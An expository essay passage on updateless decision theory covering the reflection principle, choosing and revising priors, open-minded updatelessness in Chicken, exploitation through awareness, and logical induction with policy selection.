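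If all thresholds matter equally to her, the theorem yields the Brier score, up to a constant factor. This is the square of the difference between the probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When Alice's own probability is x, she expects a probability of y to score

x(1 − y)² + (1 − x)y² = x(1 − x) + (y − x)².

Lower scores are better. The first term on the right doesn't depend on y, and the second is smallest when y equals x. If x is 0.3, Alice expects her own probability to score 0.21 and a probability of 0.5 to score 0.25. The critic concludes that an agent will always calculate that its own beliefs are the most valuable to have.

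### Trusting beliefs you can't write down

Demski replies that this holds only for alternative beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more information, or that her later beliefs will be more accurate than her present ones, even though she doesn't yet know what those more accurate beliefs are.

Levinstein's paper already allows for this. Alice gives her favourite team an even chance of winning tonight. She knows that the chance is 0.75 if Jake is pitching and 0.25 if he isn't, and she thinks he is as likely to pitch as not. Suppose Bob has looked up who is pitching, so his probability is either 0.75 or 0.25. In both cases Alice expects it to have a Brier score of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for her own, so she would rather bet with Bob's probability, whatever it is, than with hers. But if somebody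 offered her the number 0.75 without saying that it came from Bob, she would expect it to be less accurate than her own 0.5.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) builds this distinction into its notation. One symbol stands for the agent's actual probabilities, and another stands for "the expert's probabilities", which differ between possible worlds. An agent can therefore defer to an expert without knowing what the expert's probabilities are.

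The critic agrees, though he would "hardly call it a hidden assumption", and points out that philosophers have a name for this kind of trust. It is the *reflection principle*,

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

where P_A is the agent's present beliefs and P_B is the beliefs it trusts, usually its own later ones. In words, on the supposition that I will later give X a probability of y, I should give X a probability of y now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle in 1984. It implies that an agent's present probability is an average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it is to have each one, as *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) explains. Alice's probability of one half is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25.

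The principle doesn't apply to every agent. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* derives a version of it for agents that update on evidence in the standard way, always know what time it is and never forget anything. An agent that expects its memory to be erased tonight, for example, shouldn't adopt tomorrow's beliefs today.

The critic sees no need to replace the prior of an agent that does satisfy the principle. When the agent learns what its later beliefs are, it will naturally use the information in them.

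This works well for the baseball game, but it doesn't make a UDT agent ignore the lizards. Before observing anything, the agent may be certain that its later beliefs about which world it is in will be correct. It can satisfy the reflection principle and still obey the lizards on Earth, because it evaluates its policy using the probability it gave Lizard World at the start. Similarly, in Omega's game, the agent knows in advance that its belief about the coin will be more accurate after the toss, but it doesn't want its later self to choose based on that belief.

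Trusting someone's beliefs about the facts is therefore different from wanting them to make decisions with those beliefs. In Levinstein's setting the two go together, because he assumes that the agent's actions and beliefs don't affect the events it is betting on. This assumption holds for taking an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but it fails when Omega's payment on heads depends on how the agent decides on tails. In the cases that matter here, Levinstein's result therefore doesn't support the critic's conclusion, and Demski's point about Bob doesn't refute it.

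### When later beliefs don't fit inside earlier ones

Demski answers the critic by pointing to a *size problem*. To think about all the ways its later beliefs might turn out, an agent has to represent those beliefs inside its present ones. If the later beliefs are about as large as the present ones, or larger, they may not fit.

If the later self will have opinions on 100 unrelated statements and will give each one a probability of 0, 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 100 percent, it could end up in 11¹⁰⁰ different states of belief, or about 10¹⁰⁴. The earlier self would need a probability for each of these states, and a UDT agent that plans everything in advance would also need to choose a response to each. A later self that has learned new concepts may also have opinions on statements that its earlier self couldn't express.

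*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) raises another difficulty, saying that van Fraassen's reflection principle has "an air of ill-foundedness". We normally think later beliefs result from combining earlier beliefs with evidence, but the principle makes the earlier beliefs refer to the later ones. Logicians often avoid circular definitions by arranging concepts in levels, each of which may refer only to the levels below it, and the principle seems to break this rule.

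The critic takes the size problem to mean that agents may need to update because they have limited computing power. Switching to a new set of beliefs can take less computation than treating those beliefs as an observation and working out how every possible policy would respond to it. Demski says this is one way to look at it, but he worries that it leaves UDT as the ideal and makes learning a shortcut for agents that lack the computing power to follow it. He wants to show that even an agent with a working version of UDT would have a reason to change its prior.

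### Choosing a prior for a machine

Demski asks the critic to imagine that we have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a machine that runs UDT with it. We only have to choose the machine's prior. Should it be a broad one, such as Solomonoff's?

The critic says we should give the machine exactly our own prior. If its prior is broader than ours, it will make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in. If its prior includes too much knowledge, it will refuse deals we would have wanted it to accept. For example, an agent that starts out knowing how Omega's coin landed would refuse to pay.

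But nobody has a complete description of the human prior, so the critic suggests that the machine study humans to estimate it. Demski then asks whether the machine should be updateless about the human prior too, choosing its whole policy according to our best guess of what that prior is.

Suppose we have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, Q₁ and Q₂. We can't tell which is right, but the machine will be able to. Suppose also that a machine that weighted them equally would cause a catastrophe by the standards of Q₁. The critic concedes that the machine should learn which candidate is right and then use only that one.

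Demski answers, "You've invented my new decision theory for me." He thinks we are in the same position as the machine, because we don't know exactly what our prior is and are still working out which one to use with UDT. He therefore thinks we should update our prior as we learn more about which one is right, without necessarily updating on everything else. LessWrong users call this kind of compromise *open-minded updatelessness*.

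In Omega's game, such an agent would update on "Q₁ is the right prior" but remain updateless about "the coin landed tails", so it would still pay. Neither Eventual Learning nor the bargaining proposals gave a reason for treating these two kinds of fact differently.

### Puppies and rainbows

A commenter called cousin_it didn't see why the machine would have to update at all, since ordinary UDT seems to do what we want. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100 and opening the other loses $10,000. Nobody knows which is which, but a long computation would reveal it. A UDT machine that has time for the computation will do it and open the right envelope. If it doesn't have time, it will leave both alone, because opening one at random is worth −$4,950 on average.

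Demski replied with the puppies-and-rainbows example that he later used in *Geometric UDT*, with the same even odds and values of 90 and 100 per universe. The machine can choose among four policies, whose expected values depend on whether each hypothesis about human values assigns value only to what happens in its own universe.

| What the machine makes | Each hypothesis values only its own universe | Each hypothesis values both universes equally |
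|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both universes | 45 | 90 |
| Rainbows in both universes | 50 | 100 |
| Rainbows in the puppy universe, puppies in the rainbow universe | 0 | 95 |
| Puppies in the puppy universe, rainbows in the rainbow universe | 95 | 95 |

The middle column supports cousin_it. In the puppy universe, making puppies adds ½ × 90 = 45 to the expected value, and making rainbows adds nothing. In the rainbow universe, rainbows add 50 and puppies add nothing. The best policy makes puppies in the puppy universe and rainbows in the rainbow universe, for a total of 95. UDT behaves as if it had updated its prior, because what the machine makes in one universe doesn't affect the value of the other.

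In the last column, the hypotheses are nosy neighbours. Making rainbows in the puppy universe now adds 50, because the rainbow hypothesis still has a probability of one half under the prior and values those rainbows as much as any others. Making puppies there adds only 45. The comparison is the same in the rainbow universe, so the machine makes rainbows in both, for a total of 100, and gains nothing by finding out what humans value. It would get 95 by following human values in both universes, and the same by doing the opposite in both.

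Learning can fail even if the hypotheses are only partly nosy. If the rainbow hypothesis values rainbows in the puppy universe at a fraction n of their value in its own universe, making them in the puppy universe adds 50n. The machine follows human values as long as this is less than 45, so learning fails only if n is above 0.9. But if a world full of rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, learning would fail for any n above 0.09.

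Demski says that the same problem arises when a machine is learning the correct prior. Lizard World acts as a nosy neighbour, since what happens there depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose one candidate prior, Q₁, gives Lizard World a probability of zero and another, Q₂, gives it one half. A machine that weights the two equally gives it one quarter. If the lizards offer $1 million for refusing to pay Omega on Earth, refusing is worth $250,000 in expectation, while paying is worth at most ¾ × $4,950, or about $3,700. The machine therefore refuses on Earth even after learning that Q₁ is the human prior and that humans never believed in the lizards.

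If the lizards instead cared only about what the machine does when Q₂ is the human prior, the machine would pay Omega once it learned that Q₁ was right, and ordinary UDT would solve the problem, as cousin_it expected. The thought experiment therefore gives a reason to change UDT only if the candidate priors contain such links between possible worlds.

### Whether anyone would value other worlds like this

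Cousin_it objected that nosy hypotheses are hard to make sense of. In the envelope example, one would have to be that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. For a machine unsure whether it values paperclips or staples, one would be "I value paperclips, even in the world where I value staples".

Demski thinks the second one makes sense if we phrase it more carefully, as an actual agent that values paperclips wanting its counterfactual self to make them, even though that self wouldn't value them. People sometimes have preferences like this. Someone who values honesty may hope they would still have been honest if they had grown up admiring successful liars.

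A utility function scores a world based on what is true in that world, so it's not obvious how the puppy universe's score could depend on what happens in the rainbow universe. Demski answers in *Geometric UDT* that one world can contain "windows to other worlds". Somebody in the puppy universe might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow universe, and a utility function could count the rainbows in it. Even without a simulation, mathematics contains descriptions of both universes, or at least good approximations, so a utility function that depends on mathematical facts can depend on either universe. Neither approach requires believing that other possible worlds literally exist.

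A hypothesis can also be nosy because of its causal claims. It might assign value only to the puppies in its own universe, but include an Omega that simulates the rainbow universe and creates or destroys those puppies based on what the machine does there.

One could give all such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski is reluctant to do this because human values may well be nosy. He says his argument doesn't require nosy hypotheses to make sense, though. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that he thinks would be hard to remove without learning. If someone thought that nosy hypotheses *always* made sense, that could even be an argument against his position. They might be happy with UDT and regard the supposed failure to learn as one more counterfactual mugging that the agent is right to accept.

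Some readers of *Geometric UDT* took roughly this view. One thought that always making rainbows looks wrong only because the example leaves out part of what humans are like: we have probabilities for what is valuable, but we also want to follow a good process for working it out. A machine designed this way would follow that process instead of maximising an average over its possible results. Another reader suggested giving the machine the goal of matching the values it observes around it, instead of satisfying the right values everywhere. Either proposal would restore learning by changing the machine's goal, without changing UDT.

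Demski agrees that the machine should make rainbows if "50 percent puppies, 50 percent rainbows" is the best description of our preferences. But if it describes our uncertainty about values that we already have but can't yet articulate, he wants a guarantee that holds whichever values turn out to be ours. In a draft included with his reply, he concedes that wanting the machine to follow our actual values seems to assume that those values aren't nosy. His case for learning is therefore strongest when the nosy hypotheses are nonsense that we'd reject on examination, rather than descriptions of something we really care about.

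### Learning the right prior or reasoning about it

Wei Dai, who had raised the problem of gods that reward people after death, also questioned the critic's claim that priors are subjective. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he said that working out what priors are and what they should contain is part of the overall project of philosophy. He therefore doubted that Demski's examples had much to do with *learning*. Demski agreed that these philosophical problems were very closely related to his argument and that it would be good to state it in those terms.

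The disagreement affects what could justify a change of prior. An agent that has to learn the right prior needs evidence, such as facts about what humans believe. An agent that has to reason about the right prior might reject the lizards without observing anything, by concluding that a short description isn't a good enough reason to make sacrifices for a world. But a machine that already runs UDT would treat the evidence or the conclusion as another input and use its original prior to choose a response. Dai's approach therefore helps only if the philosophy is done before the machine commits to a prior, or if the machine can replace its prior afterward.

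Another commenter objected that no such replacement is safe. Facts about which beliefs an agent endorses are part of reality like any others, so somebody could punish the agent for updating on them. A predictor might, for example, reward only agents that keep their original prior after deciding that it was a bad one. When he is looking for clean theoretical results, Demski is comfortable assuming that this doesn't happen. This is weaker than ruling out all permanent entanglements, but it is still an assumption about how the world responds to the agent.

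Demski also corrects the critic's description of what the machine is learning. He says the update is justified by uncertainty about which beliefs we *normatively endorse*, meaning the ones we think we ought to use, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about "our own beliefs". This is what he means by a "correct" prior. He calls it "subjectively objective" and compares it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of morality. Roughly, our own standards determine what counts as correct, but we can still be mistaken about what those standards imply.

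Accuracy alone can't determine whether a prior deserves the agent's trust. Once Omega's coin has landed tails, the most accurate belief is certainty that it did, which has a Brier score of 0, while a probability of one half scores 0.25. If the correct prior were the most accurate one, an agent would always switch to its latest beliefs and would never pay Omega. Choosing a prior for UDT therefore requires some other sense in which one half is the right probability for a coin that has already landed.

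Demski suggests a test for coins that he admits is somewhat frequentist. He regards a toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence of tosses that seems to approach equal numbers of heads and tails, with no other pattern that his limited intelligence could exploit. Omega's coin passes this test if the sequence is all of Omega's tosses, but fails if the sequence is only the tosses after which Omega asked somebody for $100, because all of those landed tails. Choosing the first sequence already means deciding to be updateless about the toss. Lizard World is harder still, because there is no obvious sequence of newborn agents, some on Earth and some among lizards, from which to estimate a probability.

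## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

A prior can give too much weight to a strange world or leave a world out altogether. Someone who has never heard of a rule in a board game is in a different position from someone who knows the rule and doubts that it will matter. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. They worry that early AI systems will rush to commit to a policy before they have thought of everything relevant.

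An updateless agent that becomes aware of a new possibility can respond in two ways. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the possibility and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it can now conceive of, then switches to the policy that is best by that prior. It can't undo what it has already done, so it chooses only among policies that agree with its actions so far.

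Closed-mindedness keeps the agent consistent as long as it can still follow its plan. If the newly discovered rule forbids the move the agent planned, it has to improvise. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could then become open-minded, or choose the possible policy closest to the one it intended. They think the more serious problem is that the plan may still be possible but bad.

### How this differs from updating

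Updating usually means conditioning on evidence, which shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already has. If the agent is certain that one of two hypotheses is true, conditioning can't give any weight to a third. An open-minded agent adds the third hypothesis to its prior, but still doesn't condition on what it has seen.

Suppose Omega has asked for $100 after the coin landed tails, and the agent only then considers that Omega might be a fraud who would never have paid on heads. The agent keeps the coin's probability at one half and asks what probability it should have given to fraud before the toss. If the answer is 20 percent, paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × 0.8 × $10,000 = $3,950, so it still pays. It would refuse only if the answer were above 99 percent.

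Demski uses "open-minded" more broadly, so that it also covers an agent that learns which of several priors it already knew of is correct. Macé and colleagues would also like agents to revise their priors when they discover better principles for choosing them, but they leave this to later work.

### Alice and the crazy opponent

The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, after perfectly predicting how she will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves after the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash.

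A normal opponent predicts what Alice will do and chooses whatever is best for itself. It dares if she will swerve in response, and swerves if she will dare regardless. An updateful Alice who sees the opponent dare will swerve, because she would rather lose 1 than 10, so the opponent dares. An updateless Alice who has thought only of normal opponents plans to dare whatever happens, and expects to get 0.

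There is also a "crazy" type of opponent that dares whatever Alice's policy is. It needn't be irrational. In more realistic bargaining, for example, it might have committed itself because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. If Alice had known about this type from the start and given it a probability of p, she would have compared these two policies:

| Alice's response to a dare | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Expected utility |
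|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She loses 1 by swerving, even against a normal opponent, because that opponent foresees it and dares. She should swerve if p is above 1/10 and dare if it is below.

Now suppose Alice hasn't thought of the crazy type. She plans to dare and is certain that her opponent will swerve, but the opponent dares. Her prior gave this a probability of zero, so conditioning on it in the usual way would require dividing by zero. Macé and colleagues assume that she now becomes aware of the crazy type, though they note that she might instead doubt her senses. If she is closed-minded, she dares as planned. If she is open-minded, she asks what value of p she should have started with and swerves if it is above 1/10.

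If Alice's prior probability that her opponent is crazy is one half, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If it is 5 percent, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. But a normal opponent would have predicted this and swerved, so she can work out in advance that this one must be crazy and that she'll crash. She then loses 10 for the sake of the branch in which her opponent was normal, just as an agent pays Omega on tails for the sake of heads. An open-minded agent can therefore still make severe sacrifices for branches that it knows to be unreal.

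### Where the new probability comes from

Alice's decision depends on p, which the definition of open-mindedness doesn't determine. The principle of indifference divides probability equally among the hypotheses, which gives p = ½. Macé and colleagues call this unrealistic. They find it a little more realistic for her to consider her opponents' origins, such as what evolutionary processes might have shaped them and how often those processes would produce a preference for crashing.

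Economists and philosophers have proposed a rule for such cases called *reverse Bayesianism*. As Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), state it, if A and B are incompatible basic propositions that an agent already considered possible, then

P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B),

where P is the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and P⁺ is its probabilities afterward. They illustrate it with a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. If you think the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and then realise that it might be a drama and not only a thriller or a comedy, the rule says you should still think German twice as likely.

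The rule doesn't help Alice. She had considered only one type of opponent, so she has no ratio to preserve, and the rule doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new type.

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality, because discovering a possibility can change how an agent understands the old ones. Suppose you decide there is an even chance the film is a drama, and you know that five in six dramas shown at such cinemas are French. The probability of a French film rises from 1/3 to 7/12, and French becomes more likely than German. Keeping the old ratio of French to German would mean ignoring something you know about dramas. *Awareness revision and belief extension* tries to repair the rule by having the agent decide which old and new propositions correspond before assigning probabilities.

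De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disputes the common view that ordinary Bayesian theory can't handle these cases, and treats new awareness as a refinement of possibilities the agent already had. On this view, Alice might have started with a catch-all hypothesis, "some kind of opponent I haven't thought of". That might have made her more cautious about committing to dare, but she would have had to guess how an opponent she knew nothing about would react. Once she has thought of the crazy type specifically, she must still decide whether to judge her plan by her old prior or by the one she now thinks she should have had.

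### Daring in order to be noticed

Open-mindedness also lets a normal opponent exploit Alice. Suppose she will swerve once she becomes aware of the crazy type, because her revised p is above 1/10. A normal opponent foresees this, so it dares. Alice sees the dare, thinks of the crazy type, and swerves, losing 1. If she had been closed-minded, the opponent would have swerved and she would have lost nothing.

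Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense when two things are true of some opponent. The opponent does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policy the agent then considers best does worse against that opponent than its earlier policy would have done. This leads them to define two kinds of open-mindedness:

- An *ex-ante optimal* agent always switches to the policy that is best by its revised prior.
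- An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless switching would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before.

When p is above 1/10, Alice can't satisfy both standards, because swerving in response to a dare is best by her revised prior but lets a normal opponent exploit her. Her only other response is to dare, and if she does that to avoid being exploited, she behaves exactly like a closed-minded Alice. Compared with swerving, she saves 1 whenever her opponent is normal and loses 9 whenever it is crazy, so at p = ½ she does worse by 4 units on average.

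Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think the other "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". If Alice endorses her new prior and refuses to follow a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that a normal opponent will sometimes take advantage of her. This is persuasive in the example, because Alice is no worse off for having learned about the crazy type late. If she had known about it all along, she would also have swerved, and a normal opponent would have taken advantage of that too.

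Daniel Kokotajlo, whose essay on commitment races they quote, was less satisfied. In a *commitment race*, each agent hurries to commit first so that the others have to adapt. Kokotajlo pointed out that agents can influence each other's revised priors by committing to crazy strategies. Once the others become aware of such a strategy, they revise their priors and give in, so the race continues. He did think it plausible that a revised prior is harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, because behaviour an agent had already considered possible wouldn't change its prior.

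The reply in defense of the proposal was that revising your prior when you become aware of new possibilities gives others an incentive to tell you only things you would have wanted to know from the start. I think this is true if they tell you everything relevant, but it can fail if they tell you only part of it.

Suppose there is a third type of opponent, a bully, who swerves if Alice will dare but leaves her with −6 instead of −1 if she will swerve. A fully aware Alice would give the normal type a probability of 0.5, the crazy type 0.2 and the bully 0.3. Daring would then be worth −2 and swerving −2.5, so she should dare. But if she becomes aware of only the crazy type, and keeps it in the same proportion to the normal type, her probability p for the crazy type is 2/7. Daring now seems worth about −2.9 and swerving −1, so she swerves. By the fuller prior, she would have been better off never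 hearing about the crazy type, because she would have dared. A normal opponent benefits from telling her about the crazy type and has no reason to mention bullies.

### Hearing about the lizards

The proposed open-mindedness helps an agent whose prior leaves out possibilities, but it can make matters worse in Lizard World, where the prior already includes too many.

Suppose an agent whose prior doesn't include the lizards has lived on Earth for forty years and has always paid Omega. Then a visitor tells it about Lizard World. A closed-minded agent ignores the story, but an open-minded one asks what probability it should have given Lizard World at the start. If it settles on one in a million, then at the earlier stakes of $10 billion it starts refusing Omega. Its forty years of evidence against the lizards make no difference, because the revised prior is what it should have believed before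 it had any evidence.

An ordinary Bayesian who heard the same story could assign Lizard World some probability and then update on the forty years of evidence, so the lizards would have practically no influence. For an open-minded updateless agent, hearing a world described can be enough to give it influence, unless the agent's principles for setting priors assign that world a small enough weight. Under Demski's broader kind of open-mindedness, the agent could also remove the lizards if it concluded that the correct prior excludes them.

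An agent that expected visitors like this might prefer to close its mind in advance. Macé and colleagues think an ex-ante optimal agent would want to do so only if staying open-minded took more computing power, if it expected open-mindedness to produce beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now, or if others treated open-minded and closed-minded agents differently. Others might do that, for example, because a fixed policy is easier for them to simulate and therefore works better as a commitment.

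### Soto's trade-off

Exploitation through awareness is an instance of a more general problem that Martín Soto describes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He argues that whenever an agent lets its action depend on a piece of information, it can respond to the facts but may also let others influence what it does. If it ignores the information, it keeps its strategic position but may act on a mistake.

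In Chicken, a player who waits to see the other's move can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will dare. A player who commits to daring can't be exploited this way, but will crash into anyone who has made the same commitment. Even thinking about the opponent can be risky, since the player may conclude that the opponent won't yield. The player may therefore want to commit before thinking further, even though that is when it understands the game least.

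Alice's threshold shows how much this depends on the prior. She should let the dare affect her if p is 20 percent, but not if it is 5 percent. Suppose two players each think there is a 5 percent chance that the other will dare whatever happens, and both commit to daring. Each expects to lose 0.5 but loses 10, even though neither has made a mistake by its own prior.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence the agent through it. Otherwise, the agent is ignoring information just as an updateless agent would.

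He allows an exception for agents that know in advance how a fact will matter. If a fact's only use is to answer a question on a quiz show, an agent could commit to looking it up, using it on the show, and ignoring it everywhere else. It would then benefit from the fact without losing any strategic advantage. But agents usually don't know what situations they'll face, or even what there is to learn.

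In the discussion under Demski's essay, Soto concluded that, in full generality, nobody can tell safe updates from unsafe ones in advance. He objected to updating on which prior is correct because somebody might punish an agent for it, but the same objection applies to any fixed rule. Whatever facts agents update on under a rule, we can describe a predictor who rewards only agents that don't update on them. This shows that no rule is best in every possible environment, though a rule could still do well in nearly all the environments an agent is likely to meet. Soto accepts something close to this, as he thinks agents may notice that some kinds of realisation are usually safe, and that rules of thumb like this might work very well.

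He is also unsure which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Committing permanently to a prior is like staking a large part of your wealth on one bet, and cautious bettors tend to survive longer. But agents that always respond to new information may be exploited by others and lose most of what they have.

### One cake or several

Demski hoped that an agent could get some of both benefits by paying Omega on only some of its visits. Soto objected in a comment, using the proverb about having your cake and eating it. With five cakes, you can eat some and keep the others, but you can't both eat and keep any one of them. He concluded that the dichotomy remains as sharp as ever and that it is misleading to suggest anyone can overcome it, though he was happy to discuss which trade-offs people find most comfortable.

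Demski replied that the two views were compatible, and that you can also slice a single cake, which corresponds to choosing at random. For example, an agent could pay Omega with probability ½ in the original one-off game. If Omega predicts this and pays the prize with the same probability, the policy is worth ½ × (−$50) + ½ × $5,000 = $2,475 before the toss. Both this value and the average loss on tails are half what they would be if the agent always paid.

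So randomising lets the agent choose a point between the two extremes, but it still has to give up some of one benefit to get more of the other. I think Soto is right about each single decision, but his argument doesn't count against looking for a good policy over many decisions, which is what Demski had in mind.

### Whether an updateless agent already learns

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Soto's post made updateless agents sound afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Knowing something doesn't force it to abandon the policy its past self preferred, so it would need to stay ignorant only if another agent specifically punished it for learning something. Yudkowsky thought the punishing agent shouldn't be able to gain by this.

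This applies when Alice's p is 5 percent. She can learn all about the crazy type and still dare, so a normal opponent gains nothing by teaching her about it.

Soto agreed with this description of updatelessness and said he had perhaps caricatured it. His problem was how much an agent should let its actions depend on later information. Different priors give different answers, and agents must choose one before they know which is safe. Agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash, even if none of them is afraid to learn. He knew of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would all end up with priors that let them cooperate. As agents become more capable, they get better at coordinating but also at tricking one another. He compared this to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve.

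Another reader was surprised that an agent that never goes back on its plans could do predictably badly. Soto replied that the agent can't predict this from its own prior, because its policy is the best one according to that prior, but that the world is so complex that the prior will leave out a lot. An agent can include the possibility that its prior is incomplete, but the prior has to end at some point. The reader still thought that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updateful one, since it can adopt an updateful policy whenever that looks best. But the agent has to judge what looks best using the same incomplete prior.

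Yudkowsky's account has a gap in the same place. On his account, Alice should react as her past self would have wanted, but her past self had never thought of the crazy type, so she had no view about what to do on discovering one and left only the instruction to dare. To work out what her past self would have wanted if she had known more, Alice needs something like the revised prior of Macé and colleagues.

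Soto sees their proposal as a way to explore which partial commitments look good given what we know now, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off. A defender of open-mindedness replied in the thread that if the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded could be harmful, such as an opponent who punishes open-mindedness, it can take that reason into account, and its open-minded reasoning may itself lead it to stop being open-minded. If it knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that the unknown harms outweigh the unknown benefits.

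The second case seems too simple to me. An agent can have evidence that unknown harms are common without being able to name the next one. If Alice has swerved in ten games after thinking of something new, and nine of those opponents turned out to be normal, she has good reason to distrust whatever comes to mind in the eleventh.

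## Whether facts of logic and mathematics should be treated differently

Alice learns about new kinds of opponent by meeting them or hearing about them. An agent can also change its beliefs by finishing a calculation, without any news from outside. It isn't obvious whether an updateless agent should set aside the results of its own calculations as it does the result of Omega's coin toss.

### A digit of π in place of the coin

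In a *counterlogical mugging*, Omega uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is 1, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is 0, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on a 1. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so paying has the usual expected value of $4,950. In the endless version, from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega repeats this every week with the same digit. Demski asks readers who would pay forever in the coin version whether the digit's other value would keep feeling just as real to them.

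A commenter on the essay was inclined to pay in all the muggings that use a single coin toss but never in those that use a digit of π. The commenter said that the two values of the digit might seem equally likely, but a universe with the wrong one would be inconsistent with other observations or have something else wrong with it.

Mathematical facts do differ from coin flips. Even Nesov's deterministic coin would have landed heads if the hand that threw it had moved a little differently, and we can describe that world without contradiction. The digit follows from the definition of π, so it could not have been different. The agent assigns a probability of one half only because it hasn't finished the calculation.

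But the argument for paying doesn't rely on the other branch being possible. *Open problem thin logical priors* applies the self-modification argument to calculations instead of observations. An agent that is unsure of the digit cares about what happens under each possible value. Finishing the calculation changes how much it cares about each, so it has a reason to bind its later self before it calculates. The post adds that it's unclear how an agent could be updateless about logical facts, since it would need a suitable prior over them.

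Another commenter on Demski's essay suggested a natural point to stop paying. If you would have worked out the digit by yourself on day 1,000, you would have refused to pay if Omega had first appeared on day 1,001, so perhaps you should stop paying on day 1,000 even if it appeared earlier. Someone replied that if the digit had been 0, people would eventually have discovered that it was 0. On this view, the calculation would succeed whatever the digit was, so finishing it gives you no more reason to abandon the other branch than looking at a coin does.

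### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, so the digit must have a probability of 0 or 1 from the start. The usual defence of such rules is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose. Demski and colleagues point out that this defence assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as you do. That assumption is hard to apply in mathematics, because two people can start from the same axioms and one of them can have calculated for longer.

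*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, has a weaker requirement. It works like a betting market in which the price of a statement, between $0 and $1, is its probability. The traders are programs that look for mispriced statements, while a separate process proves theorems one by one. A logical inductor sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

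Suppose the market charges 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if some uncalculated digit of π is 1, and about half of these digits turn out to be 1. A trader who keeps selling such bets makes an average of about 20 cents on each. To stop those profits from growing forever, the inductor has to bring the price down toward 50 cents. Once the process has proved a particular digit's value, the price of the bet on that digit moves to $0 or $1.

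This guarantee is about the long run and lets traders make a great deal of money at first, so the earliest prices can be almost anything. An agent that was strictly updateless about logic would have to use those prices as its prior, which Demski and colleagues call "terrible".

Suppose the earliest prices give a probability of one tenth to the claim that 7 × 8 is 54. Somebody asks the agent for $100, explaining that they would have rewarded its willingness to pay with $10,000 if 7 × 8 were 54. By the earliest beliefs, paying is worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910, so the agent pays, and it keeps paying after it has learned that 7 × 8 is 56. This problem is harder to fix than Lizard World. A designer can try to choose a better prior about lizards, but the early prices are bad because the inductor hasn't had time to calculate, and only more calculation can improve them.

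### An early stage that chooses the policy

Demski proposed a compromise in December 2017, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Let Pₙ be the inductor's beliefs after n stages of calculation, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. To act at stage n, the agent first runs the inductor only as far as stage f(n). It uses those beliefs to choose a policy:

policy = the program p that maximises E(u | I follow p), with the expectation taken under P_f(n).

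The program takes the later beliefs as its input, so the agent then runs the inductor to stage n and does what p prescribes for Pₙ. The early beliefs don't need to include the answers to hard calculations, only how the agent should respond to them. The agent also occasionally tries policies at random to learn what they lead to.

In the counterlogical mugging, this agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n). With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays on easier digits, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski thinks this trade-off is real, because an agent that accepts muggings on easy calculations must take crazier possibilities seriously.

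The method also deals with Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose one box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only the second box. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. If it treats this result as settled, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. The predictor can foresee this even though it can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, so it leaves the second box empty. If a stage less powerful than the predictor chooses the policy, it can choose to take only the second box. The predictor can work this out, so the agent gets $1 million.

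Policy selection closely resembles updating late. In both, the agent decides using beliefs from an earlier stage, which advances without limit. Demski treats each n as a separate decision problem, but Soto has since described agents over time in similar terms. In his version, a small reasoner recommends policies to a larger one while slowly learning. The small reasoner may spend a long time recommending that the larger one pay Omega before it changes its mind.

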